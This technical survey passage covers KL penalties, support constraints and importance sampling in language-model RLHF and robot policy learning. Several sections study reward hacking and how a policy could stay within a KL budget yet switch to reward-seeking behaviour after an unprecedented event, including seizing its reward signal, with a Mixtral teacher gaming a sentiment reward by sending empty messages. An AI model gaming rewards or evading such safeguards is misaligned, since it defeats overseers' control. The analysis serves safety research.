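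The bound with α² can certify an improvement, but it requires absolute continuity. Suppose the old policy always writes the same two harmless tokens and earns 0. The new policy writes a harmful token with probability 0.01 at each position, and any response that contains one earns −1. Expected reward falls by 0.0199. The surrogate is 0 because every response from the old policy earns 0. With ξ = 1 the penalty is 0.0004, so the bound wrongly limits the fall in expected reward to 0.0004. An exact surrogate, which averages over the new policy's tokens, would be −0.02 and give a correct bound of −0.0204.

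Long responses make the α² bound hard to use even with full support. The surrogate is at most 2ξTα, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below 1/(T − 1). For 1,000 tokens, the two policies have to be within about 0.001 of each other in every state. In the example, truncation alone makes α equal to 0.10, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement for any response longer than ten tokens.

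### Keeping the mask or sampling from the whole vocabulary

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a direct fix in its model report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company wanted to keep top-p and top-k sampling because truncation improves response quality and prevents training on extremely improbable tokens. But according to the report, the resulting mismatch "violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training". DeepSeek's method, "Keep Sampling Mask", records which tokens the sampler allowed at each position. During training, it sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to 1. In the example, the training distribution becomes (2/3, 1/3), both ratios return to 1, and the unsupported mass is 0.

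The learner has to store the sampler's mask rather than apply top-p again with the current weights. Suppose the sampler's mask kept the first two of four tokens, and an update changes the four probabilities to 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Top-p with p = 0.9 would now keep only the first token, so the second would have probability 0. KL(old‖new) would then be infinite, and if the sampled response contained the second token, that token's log-ratio would be minus infinity. With the stored mask, the new probabilities of the first two tokens are about 0.948 and 0.052, and both ratios are finite and positive.

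The mask restores absolute continuity by restricting the policy that the learner evaluates to the tokens that the old sampler allowed. If the company later deploys the model without truncation, or with a top-p set that has changed during training, it deploys a different policy from the one used to compute the ratios.

Training can still change the excluded tokens' probabilities. The gradient no longer acts on their scores directly, but their probabilities under the full softmax also depend on the other tokens' scores. In the example, a gradient step of size 1 that makes the first token less likely raises the excluded probability from 0.10 to 0.105, compared with 0.115 without the mask.

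*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that combining top-p sampling with the mask "effectively preserves language consistency", meaning that responses do not mix languages. It gives no figures for this and doesn't separate the mask's benefit from that of top-p sampling, which by itself makes a stray word in another language less likely. Language consistency is a property of the text, so it is at best indirect evidence that the importance weights are more accurate. Yang and colleagues mention the same fix in another model, MAI-Thinking-1.

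They disabled truncation in their own runs, using a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1 and no limit on the number of candidate tokens, so the sampler covered the whole vocabulary. The measured divergence between the training and inference engines was around 0.001 nats. They don't compare runs with and without truncation, so their results can't show which approach trains better models.

Without truncation, one token in ten in the example would come from the improbable part of the distribution, and the learner would train on it, which DeepSeek's engineers wanted to avoid. Full support alone also did not make training stable. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, a run that sent new weights to the sampler after every update stayed near a score of 0.30, while a run that sent them every eight updates peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

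## A KL penalty toward an imitated policy: when an infinite penalty protects

In the cases so far, an infinite divergence was a nuisance. When someone puts a KL penalty on a policy, the same infinity can be a safeguard. Developers of language models often start with a model that imitates human text and then train it to maximise a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is another model's prediction of how much people would like a response. That prediction is sometimes wrong, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which serves as the reference policy. The learner maximises

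E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The new policy comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to a response that the reference rules out.

### The optimum keeps every zero

The best policy has a closed form. For a fixed prompt, it is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over y of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

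Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between equal distributions. First solve the formula for the reward at any response y that the reference allows:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Then average both sides under a policy π and subtract β KL(π‖π_ref). The terms in π_ref cancel, which leaves

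E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The derivation requires Z to be finite, which is always true if the reward has an upper bound. Policies that give positive probability to responses outside the reference's support have an objective of minus infinity, so they cannot be optimal.

Physicists know π* as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists were using the same form by the mid-2000s. Dymetman remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. The same form also holds for each token. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), the optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by exp(V/β), where V is the best achievable future value.

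If π_ref(y) is zero, π*(y) is zero for any finite reward and any positive β. As β tends to 0, π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

A tiny positive probability does not protect the way zero does. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 10⁻⁶ to a response that fools the reward model, which scores that response 1 and all others 0. The optimal policy gives this response 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

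Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which has a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of optimisation with such resets have the same optimum as one round with β/k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would also take the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 99.8%, but a probability of zero would stay zero after any number of rounds. This equivalence applies to the optimum, not to the course of training. In the paper's experiments, resets led to a much higher true reward than lowering β did, although the reward model scored the two similarly.

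### A zero in a policy and a zero in a world model

A KL ball around a trusted policy excludes every action to which that policy gives zero probability, which is what its designers want. The learner chooses the new policy, so it can keep the divergence finite by never taking those actions. A zero in a learned world model does not stop the event from happening, so a KL ball around that model did not protect against a catastrophe that the model had omitted.

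This protection covers consequences as well as actions. If the new policy and the reference act in the same environment, the environment's probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio of a whole run. A finite divergence over the run therefore means that the new policy produces only runs that the reference could also produce. If the reference can never wreck the machine, neither can the new policy, and we can establish this without a model of the machine.

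The reference can also assign zero probability to outcomes that should remain possible. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses the policy that generated the training data as the reference, including its temperature and other sampling settings. If those settings include top-p sampling, the optimal policy gives zero probability to every token that top-p removed, whether the token was harmful or merely unusual. The paper's analysis assumes that the policy being trained and the sampler have the same support.

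### Just above zero

Let A be any event, such as "the response contains working malware". The reference gives it probability b, the new policy gives it probability p, and the divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is at most B nats. Then

p ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/b).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version in two steps. Grouping all outcomes into "A" and "not A" cannot increase the divergence, so

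B ≥ p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − b) is never negative. So B ≥ p ln(1/b) − ln 2, which rearranges to the bound.

The bound is close to the best possible. If a policy scales up all the reference's probabilities inside A by one factor and scales down those outside A by another, the grouping step holds with equality. The table compares the bound with the highest probability such a policy can give A on a KL budget of 10 nats.

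| Reference probability of A | Bound on the new probability | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.387 | 0.386 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound guarantees a probability of at most 1% only if b is about e⁻¹⁰⁶⁹ or smaller. The exact calculation gives e⁻¹⁰⁰⁶, which is still far below the smallest positive number in double precision. One could instead lower the KL limit, but if b is 10⁻⁶, keeping A at 1% requires a limit of about 0.08 nats for the whole response, which leaves little room to learn anything.

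A single long string can have a probability this small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly and found one with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But an event like "working malware" includes every string that works as malware, and their total probability can be far larger than any one string's.

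Kwa and colleagues also prove that, if the reward's distribution under the reference has a heavy enough tail, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so its average is 2. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.0001 produces a divergence of only 0.0017 nats and lifts the average to about 202. If that extra reward is error, the policy is no better than the reference. The two open-source reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, in which case a small divergence does limit the gain in reward. They warn that future reward models may differ.

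Because of the softmax, language models usually assign these near-zero probabilities instead of exact zeros. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that training can then make a practically absent response common. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in the main comparisons. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did. In these runs, training lost rare successes more often than it found new ones. This is some evidence that near-zero probabilities stay near zero in practice, but the reward was for correct answers, and nobody was searching for a flaw in the reward.

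### When the reference is only an imitation

People trust the human demonstrators, or at least trust them never to do certain things, but the reference policy is a model that has learned to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty toward the imitator does not give the protection that a penalty toward the demonstrators would.

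Their first proposition is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. The new policy can be close to the imitator, and the trusted policy close to the same imitator, while the divergence from the new policy to the trusted one is infinite. Their example needs only one yes-or-no decision. Suppose the trusted policy takes a harmful action with probability 0, while the imitator and the new policy both take it with probability 0.005. Then

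- KL(new‖imitator) = 0,
- KL(trusted‖imitator) = ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005,
- KL(new‖trusted) = infinity.

Replacing 0.005 with a smaller positive number brings the second divergence as close to zero as desired, and the third stays infinite.

Training an imitator by log loss controls only KL(trusted‖imitator), because the demonstrations come from the trusted policy. Putting probability 0.005 on an action that the demonstrators never take raises the loss by only about 0.005 nats per decision. A careful Bayesian learner won't rule the action out either. If it starts with a uniform prior over the action's probability and sees 10,000 decisions without it, it still predicts the action with probability 1/10,002. This small probability is useful in a world model because it keeps the catastrophe possible, but in a reference policy reinforcement learning can amplify it.

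### Unprecedented events

The main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which uses every computable model of the demonstrator. Each model is a program with a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The imitator averages the models' predictions, weighting each model by its prior weight and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far.

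Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time the agent sees a certain kind of message. For each program in the mixture, we can construct a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The second program needs Δ extra bits to specify E, the reward function, a number that determines when its search for a good policy stops, and a small fixed amount of code.

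The second program's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Until E happens the two make the same predictions, so no demonstration can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same. When E does happen, programs of the second kind therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator must give every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the reward-seeking policy, and so

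KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats.

(The theorem as printed divides by log 2 where its proof multiplies, so in nats the printed bound is about twice as large. It is still true.)

If Δ is 50 bits, the whole switch adds at most 35 nats of KL divergence, however long the agent goes on acting afterwards. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages 0.0035 nats per token. Even a total limit of 10 nats would allow the switch with a probability of about 31%. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until E happens, which adds no KL divergence and leaves the full limit available for the switch.

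More demonstrations help surprisingly little. As simple events occur in them, the simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as simple as reaching a particular time step, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. The result doesn't limit how long the agent must wait for such an event, so an agent that runs only briefly may have only more complicated events to choose from.

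The stopping number in Δ also depends on the history, because it includes the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far. If that probability is around 2^(−1,000,000,000), writing the exponent takes about 30 bits. This term therefore grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the history's length, but it is not negligible compared with a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

According to the theorem, a high-reward policy exists within the budget. Whether that policy is dangerous depends on a further premise, which Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work: near-maximal values of an imperfect reward tend to come from bad behaviour, such as an agent seizing control of its own reward signal. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, one reader doubted that imitation is the weak point, arguing that if we can infer from past rewards what to reward in a new situation, we can probably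 infer from past behaviour what is normal there. Another replied that reward extends further, because people might approve of a cure for malaria even if it involved steps that no human would take. The proof does not depend on who is right, since it requires only that the imitator keep some weight on simple programs. How much weight a trained network keeps on them is an empirical question.

### Why total variation does worse

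KL penalizes actions too weakly when the reference gives them near-zero probability, but Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation instead would be worse, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximize reward become more likely. Moving 0.01 of probability from one action to another adds at most 0.01 to the total variation, whether the second action had probability 0.3, 10⁻⁶ or 0 before. The learner therefore gets the most reward by moving as much probability as the limit allows to the highest-scoring action.

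Suppose the reference gives a good answer 5% of the time, and the developers want the new policy to give it every time. This change requires a total variation of 0.95 and a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A total variation limit of 0.95 would also let the policy put 95% of its probability on a harmful response that the reference never gives, and the learner will do this if the reward model scores that response higher. A KL limit of 3.0 nats rules out the harmful response. If the reference gave that response with probability 10⁻⁶ instead of 0, the KL limit would let the new policy give it up to about 26% of the time.

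A tight total variation limit has one advantage that Cohen and colleagues do not discuss. If the limit over a whole run is 0.01, no event's probability can rise by more than one percentage point, whereas 10 nats of KL can raise an event's probability from one in a million to 76%. But the same restriction applies to good behaviour. The case for KL is strongest when the policy has to change a lot and the harmful actions have a reference probability of exactly zero.

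### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in 2024 on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning trained only the teacher. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral itself.

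The researchers could not find a good setting for the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over an episode could not exceed a budget, which was 10 nats in four runs and 20 nats in three. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

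The trained teachers learned to send empty messages, which tend to bring empty replies that the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish this pattern, after which each further empty message added almost nothing to the KL divergence. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher had only moderate success in keeping the conversation silent.

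The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. Each figure is the share of comparisons that a policy won, with 95% margins ranging from about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

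If a policy always behaves in a certain way and its KL divergence from the reference is at most 10 nats, then the reference behaves that way at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, attempts. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. They did not measure this, but it is hard to dispute. They infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, although it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

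They also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. This fits the theory, in which the switch adds to the divergence only once, and is a good reason to track the total divergence as well as the average per token.

The experiment does not test a central step of the theory. The theorem's policies are simple because they are optimal, whereas silence is simple for another reason, even though it probably earns close to the highest reward available. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues said in 2024 that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Today's models are far more capable, so that weakness is no longer a reason for reassurance.

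Later work suggests that the quality of the reward matters as much as the distance from the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low estimates where it might be wrong. Policies trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, even though they moved far from the reference. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty led to low real performance.

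### An imitator that takes the minimum

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the reference policy. They use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to ask for help when it is uncertain. It ranks the candidate models of the demonstrator by their weight given the evidence so far. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.

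Suppose the two remaining models assign three actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the models equally assigns the third action a probability of 0.05. The pessimistic imitator assigns the three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it leaves the choice to the demonstrator.

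If the true demonstrator is among the models kept, the minimum is never above the demonstrator's own probability. So an action that the demonstrator never takes has probability 0, and the zero that ordinary imitation loses is back. The same inequality gives

KL(new‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new‖trusted),

because every denominator on the left is at most as large as the one on the right. A budget of 10 nats from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as 10 nats from the demonstrators themselves. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

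The drawback is that the agent cannot always act. In the example, any policy that never asks for help has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision, and would use up a budget of 10 nats in about 45 decisions. If no action has positive probability under every model, every minimum is 0 and no action is allowed. The agent must therefore be free to refuse or ask for help, and some of its refusals will be needless. If the second model in the example were the true one, for instance, the imitator would have ruled out an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes.

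Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. They also simulated a travel agent's assistant with 17 possible actions and about half a million candidate models, using α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 20 runs, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound for this example is around 10⁵⁰, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The bound shows that the requests must eventually become rare, but the encouraging number comes from the simulation.

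All of this assumes that the true demonstrator is one of the candidate models, and no computable list is sure to include a real person. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight. Computing the imitator exactly is intractable for realistic sets of models, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They mention an ensemble of networks as a possible step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible. Ordinary language models have softmax probabilities that are never exactly zero, so the minimum over an ensemble of them is never zero either. The ensemble can make a forbidden action much less likely, but cannot bring its probability to zero. Even a perfect version would keep the agent close to what humans might do, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this could limit how far the agent surpasses humans.

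*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) develops a related method that does run on existing models, and tries it on image generation. The algorithm uses the probabilities that several models give to an output to decide whether to return a sample or abstain. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if no one knows which those are. It needs the safe models to overlap, so it too gives no answer when they disagree.

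## Robot policies cloned from demonstrations: when the reference variance shrinks toward zero

The imitators in the previous section were too permissive because they gave a small probability to actions that the demonstrators never took. A policy cloned for a robot can instead be too narrow, putting nearly all its probability near a single action, often a bad one, in states that no demonstrator visited. A KL penalty then pulls the learner toward that action.

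Robot actions, such as joint torques, are usually continuous, so many methods use a normal (Gaussian) distribution whose mean and variance depend on the state. Any two Gaussians with positive variance have the same support, and the KL divergence between them is finite, though it can be enormous.

### How the divergence grows

In a given state, let the new policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the reference have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. For a one-dimensional action,

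KL(new‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

If the new and reference policies have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1, KL(new‖reference) is 0.5 nats. If the reference's standard deviation falls to 0.01, the divergence rises to about 9,995 nats. About half of this comes from the distance between the means and half from the new policy's wider spread. The reverse divergence, KL(reference‖new), is only 4.6 nats.

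For small σ₀ the divergence grows like 1/σ₀², because almost all of the new policy's probability lies far out in the reference's tails. In the two-outcome world the divergence hardly rose as q approached zero, because P gave the catastrophe a probability of only 0.0001. With σ₀ = 0.01, an action at distance 1 from the reference's mean is 100 standard deviations away, where the density is roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. That rounds to exactly 0 in double precision, so a program that computes the density before taking its logarithm gets an infinite penalty even though the two policies have the same support.

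### Why cloning shrinks the variance

Behavioural cloning usually fits the reference by maximum likelihood. Apart from a constant, it minimises the average of

ln σ₀(s) + (a − μ₀(s))²/(2σ₀(s)²)

over the demonstrated states s and actions a. At a state where the mean misses the demonstrated action by e, the best standard deviation is |e|, so the variance falls as the fit improves. The average contains no term for any other state, so the demonstrations don't directly constrain the variance elsewhere.

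Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, examined the variance that neural network policies predict in states away from the demonstrations. In a simulated door-opening task, the variance was small near the demonstrations and close to zero away from them, where a well-calibrated policy would have higher variance. It kept falling as training continued. They attribute this to the network using its limited capacity to fit the demonstrations. The likelihood explains why nothing prevents the collapse, but the evidence that the variance falls rather than rises comes from experiments.

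### The exploding gradient

The learner minimises

average over states of [α KL(new‖reference) − E_new[Q(s, a)]],

where Q is the critic, a learned estimate of total future reward, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To differentiate this, write the action as a function of the policy's parameters and some random noise, for example a = μ + σε. The KL term is the average of ln π(a) − ln π₀(a), so by the chain rule the gradient contains

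−α × (derivative of ln π₀(a) with respect to a) = α (a − μ₀)/σ₀².

Rudner and colleagues' proposition follows from this term. At a fixed distance from the reference's mean, the term grows without limit as σ₀² approaches 0, and so does the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. With α = 1 and a distance of 1, the term is 1 when σ₀ = 1 and 10,000 when σ₀ = 0.01.

Even with a perfect optimiser, a small reference variance keeps the new policy close to the reference's mean. If Q rises with slope g near that mean, the best mean for the new policy is μ₀ + gσ₀²/α. With σ₀ = 0.01 and α = 1, a slope of 100 moves the mean by only 0.01. Where the reference's mean is a poor guess, the optimal policy under the penalty is almost as poor.

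### Locomotion and a simulated hand

Rudner and colleagues tested how the reference's variance affects learning on walking and running tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They fixed the reference's mean at a policy with 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. For an action at distance 1 from the mean, the distance term in the divergence is 50, 100 or 500 nats, respectively. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and the learner's returns collapsed or improved more slowly. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow.

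The harder tasks used a simulated five-fingered hand with 28 degrees of freedom, which had to rotate a pen or open a door. The learner had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each and received a reward only for completing the task. With a reference policy whose variance increases away from the demonstrations, the learner opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many interactions, and most other methods learned nothing useful.

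Another door experiment varied only the reference's variance. The mean was always the same, and following it alone succeeds about 80% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. With the better-calibrated variance, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Staying too close to the reference can't fully explain the failures, because copying its mean would have worked better. Unstable training is a likelier explanation, especially since the KL penalty also enters the critic's training targets and the critic's gradients exploded too.

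### Floors, heavier tails and Gaussian processes

The policies in these experiments failed even though the network and ensemble references had a lower limit on their variance, at about 0.01. This floor limits the size of the gradient, but the reference's variance is no larger in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, so the reference still pulls the learner toward poor actions in unfamiliar states.

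A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. If its scale is b, the gradient of its log-density has size 1/b at any distance from the centre, so at b = 0.01 the size is 100 instead of 10,000. But the fitted scale also gets smaller away from the demonstrations. Policies trained against a Laplace reference learned nothing useful on the hand tasks, and on one locomotion task they only slightly beat a learner that used no demonstrations. Adding an entropy bonus to the cloning loss raised the variance somewhat but left it higher near the demonstrations than elsewhere. Ensembles prevented the collapse only in some regions.

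A Gaussian process did work. It is a probability distribution over functions that makes similar predictions for similar states. Its variance at a new state is the prior variance minus a reduction for each demonstrated state nearby. With one demonstrated state, no noise, a prior variance of 1 and a standard similarity function with length scale 1, the variance at distance d is 1 − e^(−d²). That is 0.01 at distance 0.1, 0.63 at distance 1 and almost exactly 1 at distance 3. The penalty is therefore strict near the demonstrations and becomes mild as distance from them grows.

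The advantage was smaller when data were plentiful. On one running task with 15 demonstrations, ensembles and another neural-network method were competitive with the Gaussian process. With a single demonstration, the Gaussian process did as well as before, and the gap widened. The Gaussian process also took longer to train, at 47 seconds per epoch instead of 12 with 15,000 data points.

A reference with high variance helps a robot that has to explore in simulation, but it is a poor safeguard. It weakens the penalty in the unfamiliar states where Cohen and colleagues expect a reward-seeking policy to depart from human behaviour.

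### From Gaussians to flows

Since 2022, leading robot policies have moved to flow matching. A flow policy starts with random noise and moves it along a learned velocity field in small steps until it becomes an action. Unlike a single Gaussian, a flow policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task.

In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that flow policies give no measure of whether to trust their actions outside the training data. They also prove that BayesDiff, an existing method for estimating this uncertainty, gives a variance that shrinks to zero as the number of steps T grows. BayesDiff treats the network's weights as independent of the partly formed action at each step, so it adds T contributions of size 1/T², which total only 1/T. In one test with 100 steps, its estimate was 1/46 of the correct variance. Their own method accounts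 for the dependence, and its estimate was within 1%. This variance measures uncertainty about the weights rather than the spread of the policy's actions. They used it to detect failures and choose demonstrations, not to set a KL penalty.

### ReFORM: restricting the support directly

Another line of work drops the KL penalty and restricts only the support. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. It first proves that any finite limit on KL(new‖reference) keeps the new policy inside the reference's support, because the divergence is infinite for a policy that leaves it.

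The converse fails, because a policy can satisfy the support constraint and still exceed any given limit on KL divergence. In their example, the new policy and the reference are Gaussians with variance 1 and means μ and 0. The supports are identical, but the divergence is μ²/2, which exceeds any limit M once μ is above √(2M). They also prove that when the reference rules out some actions, no positive limit on Wasserstein distance enforces the support constraint, because a policy can move a little probability just outside the reference's support.

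*ReFORM* enforces the constraint by construction, using two flows. The first clones the dataset by turning noise drawn uniformly from a ball into actions. The second produces noise for the first and is trained to maximise the critic's estimate. As long as this noise stays in the ball, the cloned policy could have produced the resulting action.

A "reflection" rule keeps the noise in the ball. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and the noise is at (0.9, 0). A step of (0.3, 0.4) would take it to (1.2, 0.4), outside the ball. The rule removes the step's component along the line from the centre to that attempted point, leaving the noise at (0.81, 0.27). The corrected point is always the old point's projection onto that line, so it is never farther from the centre than the old point.

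*LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, describes a flaw in the rule. If the step is (0.3, 0), straight outward, the rule cancels all of it and the noise stays at (0.9, 0). The policy may then be unable to reach the edge of the support, even if the best actions are there.

### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues tested *ReFORM* on 20 simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, using a clean dataset from an expert and a noisy one from a poor policy. They compared it with several methods, including Flow Q-Learning (FQL), which penalises Wasserstein distance from the cloned policy, and DSRL, which steers the cloned policy's noise within limits tuned for each environment. The table shows the average of each method's per-task scores, scaled so that 0 is the lowest return of any method and 100 is the highest.

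| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, penalty tuned on clean data | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, penalty ten times stronger | 35 | 7 |
| FQL, penalty ten times weaker | 26 | 70 |

*ReFORM* used the same settings throughout, whereas FQL needed a strong penalty for expert data and a weak one for other data. Even with the better penalty for each dataset, FQL scored lower than *ReFORM*. *ReFORM* did not lead on every task, and DSRL did better on the clean maze tasks, for instance. *ReFORM* took 80 minutes per million training steps, while FQL took 40.

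The bounded noise was essential. The learner achieved nothing with Gaussian noise in its place and no reflection. A flow from Gaussian noise can in theory produce every action, so a support constraint rules out no actions.

None of the methods in this comparison used an explicit KL penalty toward the cloned policy, so the results do not show that a support constraint beats a KL constraint.

### Support or KL

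The two constraints differ most for actions the reference rarely takes. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-constrained alternative to the KL optimum, which weights actions by the exponential of the reward but not by the reference's probability. In the previous section's example with β = 0.1, the KL optimum raised the probability of a high-scoring response from 10⁻⁶ to 2.2%. If there is only one other response, the support-constrained policy raises it to 99.995%, which is better if the score is right but much worse if it is wrong.

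Flows can also bring unwanted actions into the support. A ball is connected and a flow is continuous, so the set of actions the flow can produce is also connected. If the action is a steering angle and the demonstrators always pass a post on the left or the right, the cloned policy's support contains every angle in between, including the one that hits the post. A KL penalty would discourage that angle, but a support constraint allows it as freely as any other angle in the support. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that *ReFORM* inherits the cloned policy's errors. They also find that it learns more slowly from expert data than methods that stay close to the expert.

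*LASER* adds a reward for entropy, because a policy confined to the support can still collapse onto a few actions or exploit errors in the critic. The paper proves that the entropy of the chosen noise equals a constant minus its KL divergence from uniform noise on the ball. The first flow turns uniform noise into the cloned policy, and an invertible map leaves KL divergence unchanged, so if that flow is exact, the entropy term is the usual KL penalty toward the cloned policy. In 34 of 40 settings, *LASER* came within 5% of the best average success rate among the methods compared, which included *ReFORM* and a method that approximates the KL optimum directly. The strongest results here thus come from combining the support constraint with a moderate KL penalty. *LASER* warns that a robot that stays on the support can still be unsafe, since the dataset may contain unsafe actions.

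A hard support constraint can also be too strict. *GSBR* (Xu, Berg and colleagues, 2026) does not penalize actions inside the estimated support of the cloned policy, and applies a finite penalty outside it that grows with the squared distance. On 19 simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate to 95%, from 33% for the cloned policy. Two methods that stay within the support reached 77% and 82%. But these learners could try actions just outside the support and correct the critic when it was wrong. An offline learner can't try these actions, and *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for staying within the support because the data provide no reliable way to judge actions outside it.

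## Guarantees in offline reinforcement learning that contain a density ratio

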